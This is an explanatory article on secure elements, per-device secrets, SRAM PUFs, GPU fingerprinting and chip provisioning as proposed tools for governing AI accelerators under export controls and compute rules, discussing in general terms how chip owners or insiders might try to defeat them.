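# Secure elements and per-device secrets for governing AI chips

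## What a secure element on an AI chip is for

A secure element is a small protected circuit that stores secret values and computes with them without releasing them. Bank cards, passports and phones contain such circuits. Several groups of researchers have proposed using them on AI accelerators, which are chips built to train and run AI models, such as NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. The secure element would hold a secret that no other chip shares and use it to establish the chip's identity, sign reports about the chip's work, or check whether the chip has permission to run.

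The proposals respond to the difficulty of verifying compliance with rules about computing power. The EU AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and US export controls restrict who may obtain the most powerful AI chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed such rules in the EU, the US and the UK and found that regulators rely on figures reported by developers and have no independent technical means of checking them. Export controls also give the exporting government no way to verify who is using a chip after its sale. The chip's owner then controls the building, the power supply and the network, and can unplug a monitoring device, feed it false readings or keep the chip off the internet. A regulator or manufacturer who wants a reliable report from the chip, or wants to limit its use, therefore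 needs some part of the hardware that the owner can neither read nor alter.

### Keys, signatures and certificates

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. It is one-way, meaning that anyone can quickly compute a file's hash, but nobody knows a feasible way to recover the file from the hash. Nor does anyone know a feasible way to find two files with the same hash. If a manufacturer publishes the hash of its approved firmware (the low-level code that runs a chip), an inspector can hash the firmware on a particular chip and compare the two values, which will be completely different if even one bit has been altered.

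A symmetric key is a secret number shared by two parties. If a chip and a regulator share a key K, the chip can send a report with a tag, a short value computed from the report and K. The regulator recomputes the tag and checks that the two match. An owner who doesn't know K can't alter the report without causing a mismatch. But anyone who can check a tag can also make one, so the regulator could forge reports, and an inspector from a second country would also need a copy of K.

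Public-key cryptography avoids this with a pair of keys. In elliptic-curve systems, the private key is a random whole number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG, where G is a fixed, publicly known point on a curve. Computing Q from d takes a fraction of a second, but recovering d from Q is infeasible on today's computers. A chip can therefore keep d secret and share Q freely. A regulator might, for example, use Q to encrypt a message that only that chip can read.

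The chip can use the same pair for digital signatures. It hashes a message and computes a signature from the hash and d. Anyone who has Q can check that the signature matches the message, but cannot produce a signature for a different one. If a chip signs the report "700 hours of operation in September" and its owner changes 700 to 70, the check fails. The owner could still resend last month's genuine report. To prevent this, the regulator first sends the chip a nonce, a number used only once, and the chip includes it in the message it signs.

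A regulator that receives the public key Q must also find out which chip it belongs to. A certificate is a signed statement, usually from the manufacturer, that identifies the chip, such as "Q belongs to the accelerator with serial number 4711". The regulator then needs only the manufacturer's public key to check reports from a million chips it has never seen.

All of this depends on the private key d staying inside the chip. A valid signature shows that someone used the key. An owner who has copied d onto a laptop can sign any report, and no mathematical check can distinguish it from one signed by the chip. The secure element's main purpose is to make d hard to copy.

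### Four kinds of secure hardware

Writers on AI governance use several terms for protected hardware, and the differences matter for what an attacker has to break.

A root of trust is a component that all later checks depend on and that nothing else checks. It typically consists of a small piece of unchangeable code and a public key. When the power comes on, the code starts the firmware only after verifying the manufacturer's signature on it. This is called secure boot. A secure element can fill this role, but a root of trust that only checks firmware needs no secret of its own.

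A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated region of a large processor where a customer's program runs apart from the machine's other software. According to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), its purpose is to let the chip record what software runs, restrict what that software can do, and authenticate the record with its own cryptographic identity. NVIDIA sells its version as "Confidential Computing". *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's H100 accelerator already offers it for single-chip set-ups, but that its robustness against determined attackers is unclear.

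A secure element protects only a few keys and simple operations, whereas a TEE has to protect a big, fast processor. Flashbots, a cryptocurrency research company, judged that secure elements, smart cards and trusted platform modules (small security chips on computer boards) are more secure than TEEs, though still imperfect, but slower and less capable. This favours using the accelerator for computing and a much smaller circuit to store the secret.

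A hardware security module is a separate appliance or plug-in card that guards an organisation's keys. In these proposals, it would protect the manufacturer's certificate-signing key or the key an issuer uses to sign operating licences.

| Hardware | Where it would sit | What an attacker gains by breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure element | In a corner of the accelerator die, or as a small chip beside it on the board | Power to sign false reports in that chip's name |
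| Root of trust | In fixed memory on the die, often within the secure element | Power to run altered firmware |
| Trusted execution environment | Across the accelerator's computing cores and memory, usually together with the server's main processor | Sight of the workload, or control over it |
| Hardware security module | Off the board, at the manufacturer or issuer | Power to certify false chips or license any chip |

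A secure element built into the chip's die would be more secure than a separate part on the board, but it would take longer to deploy. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, pointed out that signals which never leave the die are much harder to modify. But changing the die requires the manufacturer's help. The paper estimated that altering the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older accelerators would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier AI development. A separate part could arrive sooner, perhaps as a replacement for the network card or for the management controller that supervises the server, but an attacker could more easily separate it from the accelerator.

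Rohlf (2024), in an essay on his own website, added that circuits on the die take up room that could hold more computing cores. A secure element seems to need little of that room. One design in Ansari's survey needs fewer than 40,000 transistors for each security block, so even 10,000 blocks would use about half a per cent of an H100's 80 billion transistors.

### An owner who may be the attacker

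Much of this technology is already on the market. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found many of the needed features in chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA. Google already checks remotely that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised, but it is checking its own chips to protect them from outside attackers.

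Cloud computing comes closer to the governance case, because a customer using a trusted execution environment (TEE) may distrust the company that operates the machine. But *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) explains that current TEEs are not secure against physical attacks, and that their users must trust people with physical access not to attempt any. A customer can reasonably trust a large cloud company with a reputation to lose, but a regulator can hardly trust a buyer of smuggled accelerators in the same way. CNAS, too, concluded that commercial versions of these technologies generally lack defences against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

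Some consumer products work against their owners' wishes. An iPhone blocks unauthorised applications, and some video games use a trusted platform module to stop players from cheating. Rohlf compared the governance proposals to digital rights management, the technology that stops buyers from copying films and games. He granted that the iPhone's protected processor has largely held up in recent years, but argued that anyone trying to evade an export-control regime would invest far more than people who want to unlock a phone. Phones show that hardware can resist its owner when attackers spend what they have been willing to spend so far. It remains an open question whether hardware could resist a state that can buy many accelerators and destroy some of them while learning how to open the rest.

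*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists untrusted surroundings among the severe, unsolved problems of on-chip verification. It also warns that fixing a flaw in the security features could mean replacing millions of costly chips.

### Three adversarial settings

How much protection a chip needs depends on what its owner would risk to defeat that protection. CNAS examined three contexts, which it called minimally, covertly and openly adversarial. It used "adversary" in the usual computer-security sense of anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, including an ordinary company evading a regulation.

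In a minimally adversarial setting, most owners comply, and the hardware mainly has to prevent errors and simple attempts to cheat. A domestic reporting rule for established cloud companies might be one example. Signed firmware and the chip's existing features could provide much of the protection needed. Ansari suggested that cooperative providers could start with the performance counters already on accelerators, but rated these the weakest option against a hostile owner because they were designed for debugging and firmware can access them.

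A covertly adversarial owner is willing to cheat, but only if it can avoid being caught. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell the idea that cheating is not worthwhile when the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. The hardware must therefore be tamper-evident, so that interference leaves traces, and inspectors must be able to examine it. The owner must also be unable to restore broken seals. Inspectors can check a sample instead of every chip. If an owner has opened 100 of 10,000 chips and inspectors pick 300 at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one broken seal, provided that the seals always show the damage.

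Evidence of tampering does not deter an openly adversarial owner, such as a buyer who has smuggled accelerators into a country beyond the regulator's reach, so the chip has to protect itself. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes tamper-responding hardware, which deletes its secrets or destroys itself in response to interference. CNAS estimated that leading firms could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years.

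Researchers disagree about which of these standards to aim for. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) calls for a device with no technically viable bypass, even by highly sophisticated physical tampering, unless the bypass leaves the device permanently inoperable. Ansari argues instead for tamper-evident assurance, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections of nuclear materials. Ansari's standard is easier to meet and suits a treaty whose members admit inspectors. It offers little protection if no inspector will see the chips again after export, or if a member leaves the treaty and keeps its chips.

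### How the proposals developed

Early work focused on evidence about training. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that developers save snapshots of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, as a "training transcript", according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). In the CNAS report, published on 8 January 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers sketched a hardened security module for every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware and, where required, its licence were valid and up to date.

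Ten days later the research organisation RAND published *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues. Its abstract, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, describes two mechanisms for limiting the use of US-designed chips and the threats they might face. One idea from that work is the "fixed set", a group of accelerators with fast connections to one another and deliberately slow connections to anything outside, so that owners cannot easily combine many groups into one large training cluster.

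*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea with a design called flexHEG, which places a general-purpose secure processor between the accelerator and the outside world and encloses both in a protective casing. The processor could read, block or encrypt data passing between them, and would accept new rules only if k of n authorised parties had signed them. Its design would be open source so that owners could check it for hidden surveillance. A companion project aimed to build demonstration units from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 each, without trying to meet the full security requirements.

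A three-part series for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency developed the design in April 2025. In the last part, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie argue that the design offers the greatest advantage in agreements between states. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) instead proposes adding licence checks through a firmware update, and *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building them into thousands of small blocks across the chip.

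### Reporting and access control

These proposals put the secure element to two uses, which CNAS called verification and operating licences.

In the reporting scheme that O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip creates its key pair, ideally in a dedicated security module, and shares the public key before any measurement begins. A meter then records something like clock cycles, the chip signs the reading with its private key, and the regulator checks the signature. The signature establishes which chip sent the reading but not whether the meter counted correctly, and O'Gara and colleagues list tampering with meters among the likely attacks. An owner may also leave some chips out of the reports. A regulator can notice a missing report only if it knows that the chip exists, which is one reason CNAS wanted a way to track the ownership of data-centre chips.

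For access control, the chip receives a limited permission signed by the issuer and verifies it with the issuer's public key before continuing to work. The owner may read this key but must not be able to replace it or override the result of the check. The chip also needs its own identity, because a permission meant for one chip should not unlock another.

If an owner removes the secure element from a chip in a reporting scheme, the chip can no longer send valid reports, which attracts attention. In a licensing scheme, removing it leaves the owner with an unrestricted accelerator, unless the rest of the chip cannot run without the element. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider tamper evidence sufficient for verifying past use, but ask for hardware that disables the accelerator where the owner has to give guarantees about future use. They also describe a combined scheme in which the issuer renews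 a licence only after auditors have received evidence that the chip's use so far has met the agreed terms. An owner who stops reporting can then keep computing only until the current licence expires.

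## Where a chip keeps its secret

An accelerator needs its own secret, called the device secret, every time it starts. Ordinary working memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so the secret has to come from somewhere else. A manufacturer can write it permanently into the silicon or store it in a small battery-powered memory. Alternatively, the chip can regenerate the secret from accidental differences between its transistors, using a circuit called a physical unclonable function (PUF).

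The manufacturing process limits which kinds of memory can hold the secret. According to *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, manufacturers make AI accelerators on processes below 7 nanometres (nm), a label for a generation of transistors. Some older kinds of memory don't work on those processes.

| Storage | Writing a bit | Reading a bit | Survives loss of power | Works on a leading-edge process | Left in the unpowered chip |
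|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eFuse | A strong current breaks a thin link | Check whether the link conducts | Yes | Yes, but each fuse is large | A gap in the link |
| Antifuse | A high voltage breaks through a transistor's insulation | Check whether current gets through | Yes | Yes | A tiny conducting path |
| Battery-backed memory | Ordinary memory write | Ordinary memory read | While the battery lasts | Yes | Live voltages, until the battery fails |
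| Flash | A voltage traps electrons inside a transistor | Check when the transistor switches on | Yes | No | The trapped electrons |
| SRAM PUF | None; manufacturing fixes the value | Read a memory cell straight after power-up | Yes, by regeneration | Yes | Slight differences between transistors |

### Fuses and antifuses

An eFuse is a strip of metal or polysilicon with a narrow middle. To write a bit, the chip sends a dense current through the strip until it breaks. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Growing Need for OTP* (one-time programmable memory) reports that debris from the break can later grow back, and that eFuses have not shrunk along with transistors, so arrays rarely exceed four kilobits. Four kilobits can hold sixteen 256-bit keys, which is enough for a chip that needs only one device secret.

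An antifuse works the other way round. It starts as a transistor with an intact insulating layer, and a high voltage breaks through the layer to create a permanent connection. *Scalability, Security and Reliability with One-Time Programmable Non-Volatile Memory*, a page from Synopsys, which sells antifuse memory, says that the technology needs no special masks or manufacturing steps. Independent evidence that it is in mass production comes from TechInsights (2018), which took apart a Samsung memory chip and found arrays of antifuses. *Memory*, a research page from TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, describes a 16-kilobit antifuse array on a 5 nm process that had fewer than one wrong bit in a billion and kept its data for ten years at 125 °C.

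Programming a fuse or an antifuse leaves a permanent physical mark, which an attacker can look for while the chip is off. In *Defense-in-Depth*, Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2019) judged antifuses harder to read under an electron microscope than blown fuses, though not impossible.

Some designs for AI chips already specify antifuses. In one variant of the embedded off-switch, each security block holds a 256-bit key, and in another each holds 10,000 secret bits. The main version stores no secret. Its designer wires the same issuer's public key into every chip, which is enough to check a permission but not to prove the chip's identity.

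### Batteries and flash

Battery-backed memory is ordinary memory with its own small battery. Its main advantage is that the chip can erase it quickly. When a sensor detects an intrusion, it connects the memory to ground, which erases the key. Rahman and colleagues criticize this approach because traces of the data can outlast the erasure long enough for an attacker to copy them, and because an attacker with a laser can read the cells while the battery is powering them. The battery also limits the chip's life, since an honest owner's chip loses its identity if the battery runs flat in a warehouse.

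Flash stores a bit by trapping electrons on a conductor surrounded by insulation, which changes the voltage at which the transistor switches on. Unlike a fuse, a flash cell can be rewritten, but flash is hard to put on the same die as modern logic. Semiconductor Engineering's *Embedded Flash Scaling Limits* expected embedded flash to stop shrinking at 28 or perhaps 22 nm. The chip-design software company Cadence gives complexity, reliability and cost as the reasons. Magnetic and resistive memories are the likely replacements. Intel has declared both ready for production, according to WikiChip Fuse's *Intel Expands 22FFL With Production-Ready RRAM and MRAM on FinFET*, but on a 22 nm process, several generations behind an accelerator's.

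A secure element on its own chip can use an older manufacturing process and keep its key in flash. A plain flash chip beside the accelerator would be a poor substitute, because the key would have to cross the circuit board, where an attacker could intercept it.

### Regenerating a key with an SRAM PUF

Static random-access memory (SRAM) is the fast memory in a processor's caches. Each cell is built around two inverters, circuits that output the opposite of their input. Each inverter feeds the other, so the pair can settle in one of two states, 0 or 1. When the memory powers on, before any value is written, slight differences between the transistors push each cell toward one state, and most cells settle in the same state every time.

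In *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, Wang, Selimis and colleagues (2020) measured SRAM power-up patterns on 16 Arduino boards. About 86 per cent of the cells gave the same value in each of 1,000 power-ups. Two patterns from the same chip differed in less than 3 per cent of their bits, while patterns from different chips differed in 40 to 50 per cent.

A key has to be exactly right, however. A procedure called a fuzzy extractor removes the errors in these steps:

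1. The chip powers up and reads its pattern, R, before any program has used the memory. A simple reset may not be enough, since old data can survive it.
2. At enrolment, usually in the factory, the chip picks random secret bits and encodes them with an error-correcting code. The result is a codeword, C.
3. The chip stores the helper data W = R ⊕ C, where ⊕ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. It then deletes R and C. Anyone may see W.
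4. At a later start, the chip reads a slightly different pattern, R′, and computes W ⊕ R′. This equals C, except in the positions where the pattern has changed.
5. The code corrects those errors and recovers C. The chip computes W ⊕ C to get back the original R, and hashes R into a key.

Suppose the code repeats each secret bit five times. To enrol the bit 1, the chip uses the codeword 11111. If its five cells read 01101, the helper data is 10010. At the next start one cell flips and the cells read 01001. Combining this with the helper data gives 11011, and a majority vote recovers the 1. An attacker who reads the helper data learns which cells agree with one another, but not whether the secret bit is 0 or 1, as long as each cell is equally likely to hold either value.

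### How many errors the code must correct

More bits flip when the chip is hotter or colder than it was at enrolment. *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 28 microcontrollers of two closely related models, all enrolled at 25 °C. Later readings at that temperature differed from the reference by about 4 per cent on both models. At 50 °C the average error was 5.4 per cent on one model and 7.7 per cent on the other, and the worst reading reached 11.4 per cent. Cooling the boards to 10 °C also increased the errors.

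With an error rate of 10 per cent, a code that repeats each bit 11 times fails when six or more of the 11 cells flip. If the cells flip independently, the probability is

P = Σ (from k = 6 to 11) C(11, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(11−k) ≈ 0.0003,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k cells out of 11. A key bit therefore fails about 3 times in 10,000. But a 128-bit key needs every bit to be right, and 1 − (1 − P)^128 is about 0.037. The chip would get the wrong key in 3.7 per cent of its reconstructions. Designers commonly aim for one failure in a million, according to *PUF for the Commons* (2023). *A Robust SRAM-PUF Key Generation Scheme Based on Polar Codes* (2017) asks for one in a billion, and assumes error rates of 15 to 25 per cent.

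*PUF for the Commons* combines repetition with a second code, the Golay code, to correct errors that remain after the majority votes. The Golay code turns 12 bits into 24 and can correct any three errors among them. Eleven such blocks cover a 128-bit key. Once the majority votes have reduced the error rate to 0.0003, the chance that any block contains four or more errors is just under one in a billion. Storing each of the 24 bits in 11 cells, across all 11 blocks, takes 2,904 memory cells, a trivial amount on an accelerator.

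More repetition also weakens the secret if the cells favour one value. In the memory that *PUF for the Commons* tested, 59.6 per cent of the bits were ones. Suppose an attacker learns from the helper data that, in a group of 11 cells, eight hold one value and three hold the other. The eight are probably ones, by odds of (0.596/0.404)^5, or about 7 to 1, so the attacker can use those odds to guess the secret bit. For 192 bits of encoded data, the remaining uncertainty fell from 182 bits without repetition to 82 bits with 13 repetitions, well short of a 128-bit key. A designer can compensate with more cells, or use only the most stable ones. The design in *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) selects cells so strictly that its code has to correct only one error.

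Age seems to matter less than heat. Wang and colleagues switched their boards on and off for two years, and the average error rose from 2.49 to 2.97 per cent. Holding a value gradually reduces the difference between transistors that made the cell tend to take that value. The decline was slower than predicted from earlier tests, which used high temperature and voltage to speed up ageing. The researchers worked for Intrinsic ID, which sells PUF technology. Their boards ran at room temperature and used much older chips than an accelerator does, so the result may not apply in a hot data centre.

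Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, found a usable SRAM PUF in graphics processors. They read the start-up patterns of 17 devices on NVIDIA GTX 295 cards. Repeated readings from one device differed by about 5 per cent, and readings from different devices by 40 to 60 per cent. After a driver update, however, the software cleared much of the memory before it could be read, and they could not access the memory on a newer card. An outsider therefore can't rely on finding a PUF in an accelerator. The manufacturer would have to provide one, preferably with a circuit that keeps ordinary software from reading the pattern, because anyone who can read it can impersonate the chip.

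### Fingerprinting a whole GPU

Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a GPU without any key. They were concerned that an owner could extract a chip's key, move the chip abroad, and leave a decoy to answer location checks.

Their program times a race between the GPU's processing units, of which NVIDIA's H200 has 132. In each round, one thread on each unit tries to add 1 to a shared counter, and the value it finds there shows how early it arrived. Small hardware differences make the order vary from chip to chip. The verifier sends a number, the seed, that determines which thread races on each unit and how long it waits first. Each seed produces a different fingerprint, so an owner can't reuse an old answer.

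Tee and Happel rented 24 H200s and ran the program on each chip ten times with each of two seeds, making 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each chip and seed, they registered eight runs and used the other two as tests. The closest registered fingerprint belonged to the wrong chip in 1.2 per cent of tests. When they took the better match from two runs, they made no errors, although the 95 per cent confidence interval allows for an error rate of up to 1.5 per cent.

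These figures come from choosing among 24 known chips. The test always accepted the nearest match, so it didn't measure how often a verifier would mistake an unregistered chip for a registered one. A decoy would pass only if the verifier made that mistake, and taking the better of two runs also gives the decoy two chances.

Tee and Happel also did not test whether the method resists imitation. They state that it is secure only if an owner cannot simulate the chip quickly enough or speed up the program, and they leave both questions to future attack exercises. The margin for a location check is small. If an owner made the 2.9-second run 1 per cent faster, for example by overclocking, the 29 milliseconds saved would hide a move of about 2,900 kilometres, given the speed of signals in optical fibre. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs so that an owner could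 not prepare for all of them.

It is also largely untested whether the fingerprints survive transport, power cycles, temperature changes or years of use. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) gives some evidence of stability for a different fingerprint, a map of how long each processing unit takes to reach memory. The map hardly changed on an RTX 5090 under full load for six hours. But Alpay and Alpay tested whether the map could tell chips apart on two different products, which is much easier than telling apart two chips of the same model. For the harder case they rely on earlier work such as *DRAWNAPART* (2022), which distinguished identical devices by the speeds of their graphics units. An owner could also record a map that never changes and send the recording in place of a new measurement.

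Unlike a stored key, a fingerprint doesn't require anyone to load a secret into the chip or protect one inside it. Tee and Happel's method needs only software. But someone trustworthy must enrol every chip before it is sold, and each seed can be used for only one check. Collecting enough seeds for one check a day for five years, with eight runs per seed, would take about 12 hours per chip. The resulting database must stay secret, since anyone who steals it can answer the challenges. A stored private key, or one derived from a PUF, needs no secret database. The chip can also use it to sign reports, whereas a fingerprint only identifies the hardware that answered.

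### When the chip reads the secret

A chip has to read its secret to use it. Rahman and colleagues describe how the key leaves its storage cells, crosses metal wires and enters registers, the small memories that feed the computing circuits. While the key is in the wires or registers, an attacker who has opened the package may be able to read it by touching a wire with a fine probe, or by shining infrared light on a register through the back of the silicon. Encrypting the stored key does not remove the problem, because the chip must decrypt it before use.

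PUFs have the same weakness. Petrie and Aarne value them because someone who scans an unpowered chip finds no stored key. But when the chip starts, the PUF's pattern and the key derived from it pass through wires and registers like any other data. Zeinzinger and colleagues add that the firmware must overwrite the pattern after use, or another program could read it from memory.

A PUF with enough randomness for many keys can limit the exposure, because the chip doesn't have to read the same key repeatedly. Petrie and Aarne point out that this does not help with encrypted data stored on the device, because the chip must regenerate the original key each time it decrypts that data. They also suggest building a PUF into the enclosure, so that an attacker would destroy it before reaching the wires.

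A GPU fingerprint has no permanent key that an attacker could intercept in this way. But its responses pass through software and a network that the owner controls, and an owner who collects enough of them may learn to predict the next one.

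## Loading the secret after fabrication

Fuses and antifuses leave the foundry blank, so the chip has to receive its device secret later. The foundry prints every die by shining light through the same photomasks, plates that carry the pattern for each layer, so a secret drawn into the pattern would be identical on every chip. The foundry would also know the secret. El Massad, Zhang and colleagues (2017) point out in *Logic Locking for Secure Outsourced Chip Fabrication* that a foundry receives the full layout and can work back from it to the logic gates and the function they compute.

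Provisioning means giving each chip its own secret, certifying its public key and recording its identity. It often involves several companies. An owner who wants to forge reports may find it cheaper to bribe someone on the production line than to open a finished chip, and a leak during provisioning can expose many chips at once.

### From the wafer to the registry

Caliptra is an open-source root of trust that designers can build into data-centre processors and accelerators. According to CHIPS Alliance (2025), the industry group that maintains it, Google, Microsoft and AMD have committed to using it in some of their chips, and it occupies about a quarter of a square millimetre. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* describes how to test the chip, load its secret and certify it. With packaging and a governance registry added, the sequence runs as follows:

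1. At wafer test, a machine touches each die with fine probes and runs test patterns through it. The die holds no secret yet, but a dishonest worker could report good dies as faulty and sell them. The buyers would then have accelerators that no registry lists.
2. An assembly company cuts up the wafer and mounts the good dies in packages. Its staff could keep some dies or substitute others.
3. At final test, a machine checks the packaged chip. The tester then uses a digital token, similar to a password, to move the chip into its manufacturing state. Anyone who has copied the token could do the same with a stolen chip.
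4. A provisioning station, which may be the same machine, gives the chip its device secret. It also loads a hash of the public key that the chip will use to check its firmware. Malicious software on the station could copy a secret that the station supplies, or load one secret into several chips. It could also load the wrong hash, so that the chip would accept an attacker's firmware.
5. The chip derives a key pair from its secret and sends out a certificate signing request, a file that contains the public key. A hardware security module checks the request and signs a certificate. Someone along the way could try to substitute a request for a key pair of their own. If the module signed it, they would have a certified identity that works without a chip.
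6. The tester moves the chip into its production state, which closes most of the debug ports. If a worker diverts a chip before this step, its buyer may be able to use those ports to study or alter it.
7. The manufacturer enters the chip's public key, serial number and buyer in the device registry. An insider could leave out a chip, or add a public key that belongs to no chip.

Caliptra records the chip's state in fuses, so the chip can move forward through the states but never back. A new die starts in a raw state in which almost nothing works. Testers can unlock it up to eight times and lock it again after each round, which protects it while it travels between factories. Once the chip is in production, an engineer must present a valid signature to debug it, and the manufacturer can define up to eight levels of access. A repair state reopens the debug ports to anyone with the right token.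 A chip can enter a scrap state at any time without a token, and it then erases the secrets in its fuses.

Replacing the signing request is attractive to attackers because it requires no access to the chip's secret. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that the first version of Caliptra did not fully prevent this attack. In the newer procedure, the chip attaches a tag to its request, and the hardware security module checks the tag before signing. The chip and the module must share a key to do this, so a thief who obtained that key could still forge requests. CHIPS Alliance's specification does not cover the security of the factory itself.

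Trippel, Munjal and colleagues distinguish three commercial arrangements in *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*. A cloud company that designs its own chips can load the secrets and sign the certificates itself. If it orders chips from a vendor, the vendor loads the secrets and collects the signing requests, and the cloud company signs them when the chips arrive. For chips sold on the open market, the vendor loads the secrets, signs the certificates and ships them with the chips. Most proposals for governing accelerators concern chips on the open market, so a regulator would have to either trust the vendor's certificates or collect the public keys and sign its own certificates before the chips reach buyers.

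### Injecting a secret or generating it on the chip

A computer outside the chip, called a provisioning station, can inject the secret by picking a random value and writing it into the fuses. Alternatively, the chip can draw the value from its own random number generator and release only the public key. Caliptra supports both methods with a 512-bit value. To generate the secret on the chip, the tester sets a request bit. The chip's permanent code then confirms that the chip is still in its manufacturing state, reads 512 random bits and passes them to the circuit that controls the fuses.

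O'Gara and colleagues prefer generating the secret on the chip for governance. Injection is safe only if the station deletes its copy, and nobody can tell from a finished chip whether it did. But injection lets the manufacturer use a random number generator that it has tested thoroughly, and the chip doesn't need its own. Injection can also provide the second copy of the secret that the verifier needs in systems based on symmetric keys.

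The SecurID login token worked in this way. It displayed a short code that changed at regular intervals, computed from the time and a secret seed, and the customer's server used the same seed to compute the same code. RSA, the manufacturer, kept records of the seeds, and intruders stole some of these records in 2011. Anyone who has a token's seed can compute its codes without the token. A manufacturer that kept the secrets it injected into accelerators would run the same risk. A breach would also be harder to repair, because an accelerator with its only secret in fuses cannot receive a new one, whereas RSA's customers could replace a cheap token.

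Generating keys on the chip avoids such a database, but the chip must then generate strong keys. In 2017, researchers disclosed a flaw called ROCA in a software library that generated keys for the RSA public-key system on chips from Infineon, a maker of security chips. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key. Infineon's library chose primes of a restricted form, which made them much easier to find. For vulnerable key lengths, an attacker could compute the private key from the public key alone, even if the private key had never left the chip.

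A chip that uses elliptic-curve keys can't repeat this particular mistake, because it needs no primes. A poor random number generator would be equally damaging, though. Suppose a fault limits the generator to 2^32 different secrets, about 4.3 billion, even though each one looks like 512 random bits. An attacker who understands the fault can compute the public key for every possible secret and look up any chip in the list. The manufacturer might notice the problem because some chips would have the same public key. Among 100,000 chips, the expected number of matching pairs is

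(100,000 × 99,999 / 2) / 2^32 ≈ 1.2,

which gives about a 69 per cent chance of at least one match. With 2^48 possible secrets, a number that a well-funded attacker could still search, the chance of a match falls to about 1 in 56,000. Comparing public keys will therefore reveal only the worst faults. The manufacturer also has to test the generator itself, and it has to do so before it closes the debug ports.

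### Write-only key slots

An injected secret needs protection both during loading and afterwards. Trusted Firmware-M's *RSE key management* describes how Arm's Runtime Security Engine (RSE), a security subsystem for larger chips, protects the secret. The chip disables debugging during loading, and the secret arrives encrypted. It goes into a key slot that is write-only on production chips, so the station can fill the slot but no software can read the secret back.

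When the chip starts, it copies the keys from these slots to a key manager over a private connection that software can't reach. A second private connection carries a key to the encryption circuit, which also has a write-only register. Software can have data encrypted with a particular key without ever handling the key. After the startup code derives the other keys it needs, it disables the original keys until the next reset.

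An attacker might also try to change a stored key, for example by changing more of its 0s to 1s until the key is easy to guess. Arm's memory allows a 0 to become a 1 but never the reverse, so any change reduces the number of zeros in the key. The chip stores the original number of zeros and checks the key against it at each start. If this count is stored as an ordinary binary number in the same kind of memory, the attacker can't lower it to match the changed key, because changing a 0 to a 1 only makes the number larger.

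The encryption during loading gives weaker protection. One of the keys Arm uses for this is built into the circuit design. Caliptra also has such a key, which the chip uses to decrypt the device secret stored in its fuses. Since photomasks print the same circuit on every die, such a key is the same on all chips of a design, and the foundry can find it in the layout. Encryption with this key would protect the secret from a worker who copied data from the provisioning station, but not from one who also had the foundry's files.

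### Graphcore's design for a hostile factory

The British company Graphcore makes an AI accelerator called the Intelligence Processing Unit (IPU). *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes experimental security features that Microsoft and Graphcore added to one IPU model, the GC200. The researchers trusted the chip's designers and the people who issue its certificates, but assumed that attackers controlled every step after the design went to the foundry, including loading firmware and collecting signing requests.

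Graphcore's accelerator keeps its device secret in a separate microcontroller on the circuit board. The first time the microcontroller starts with its new firmware, a small unchangeable program called the primary bootloader generates the secret with a hardware random number generator. It writes the secret to flash memory and permanently blocks all other firmware from reading it. The secret never leaves the microcontroller, so even Graphcore has no copy.

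This works only if the bootloader is genuine. A factory that installed its own version could make the microcontroller adopt a secret that the factory had chosen. Vaswani and colleagues therefore propose the following procedure:

1. Graphcore encrypts the firmware, including the bootloader. It puts the decryption key in a hardware security module and sends the module and the encrypted firmware to the board manufacturer.
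2. At the test station, the microcontroller presents a certificate for its own public key. The module checks the certificate and uses the public key to encrypt the firmware key. Only that microcontroller can decrypt the result, so the station passes on data that it cannot read.
3. The microcontroller decrypts and installs the firmware. After a reset on the finished board, it draws its device secret and produces signing requests for its identity keys.
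4. The board tester collects these requests. It also sends a nonce to the bootloader, which returns a signed statement containing the nonce.
5. Graphcore checks the requests and the statement, and then issues the certificates.

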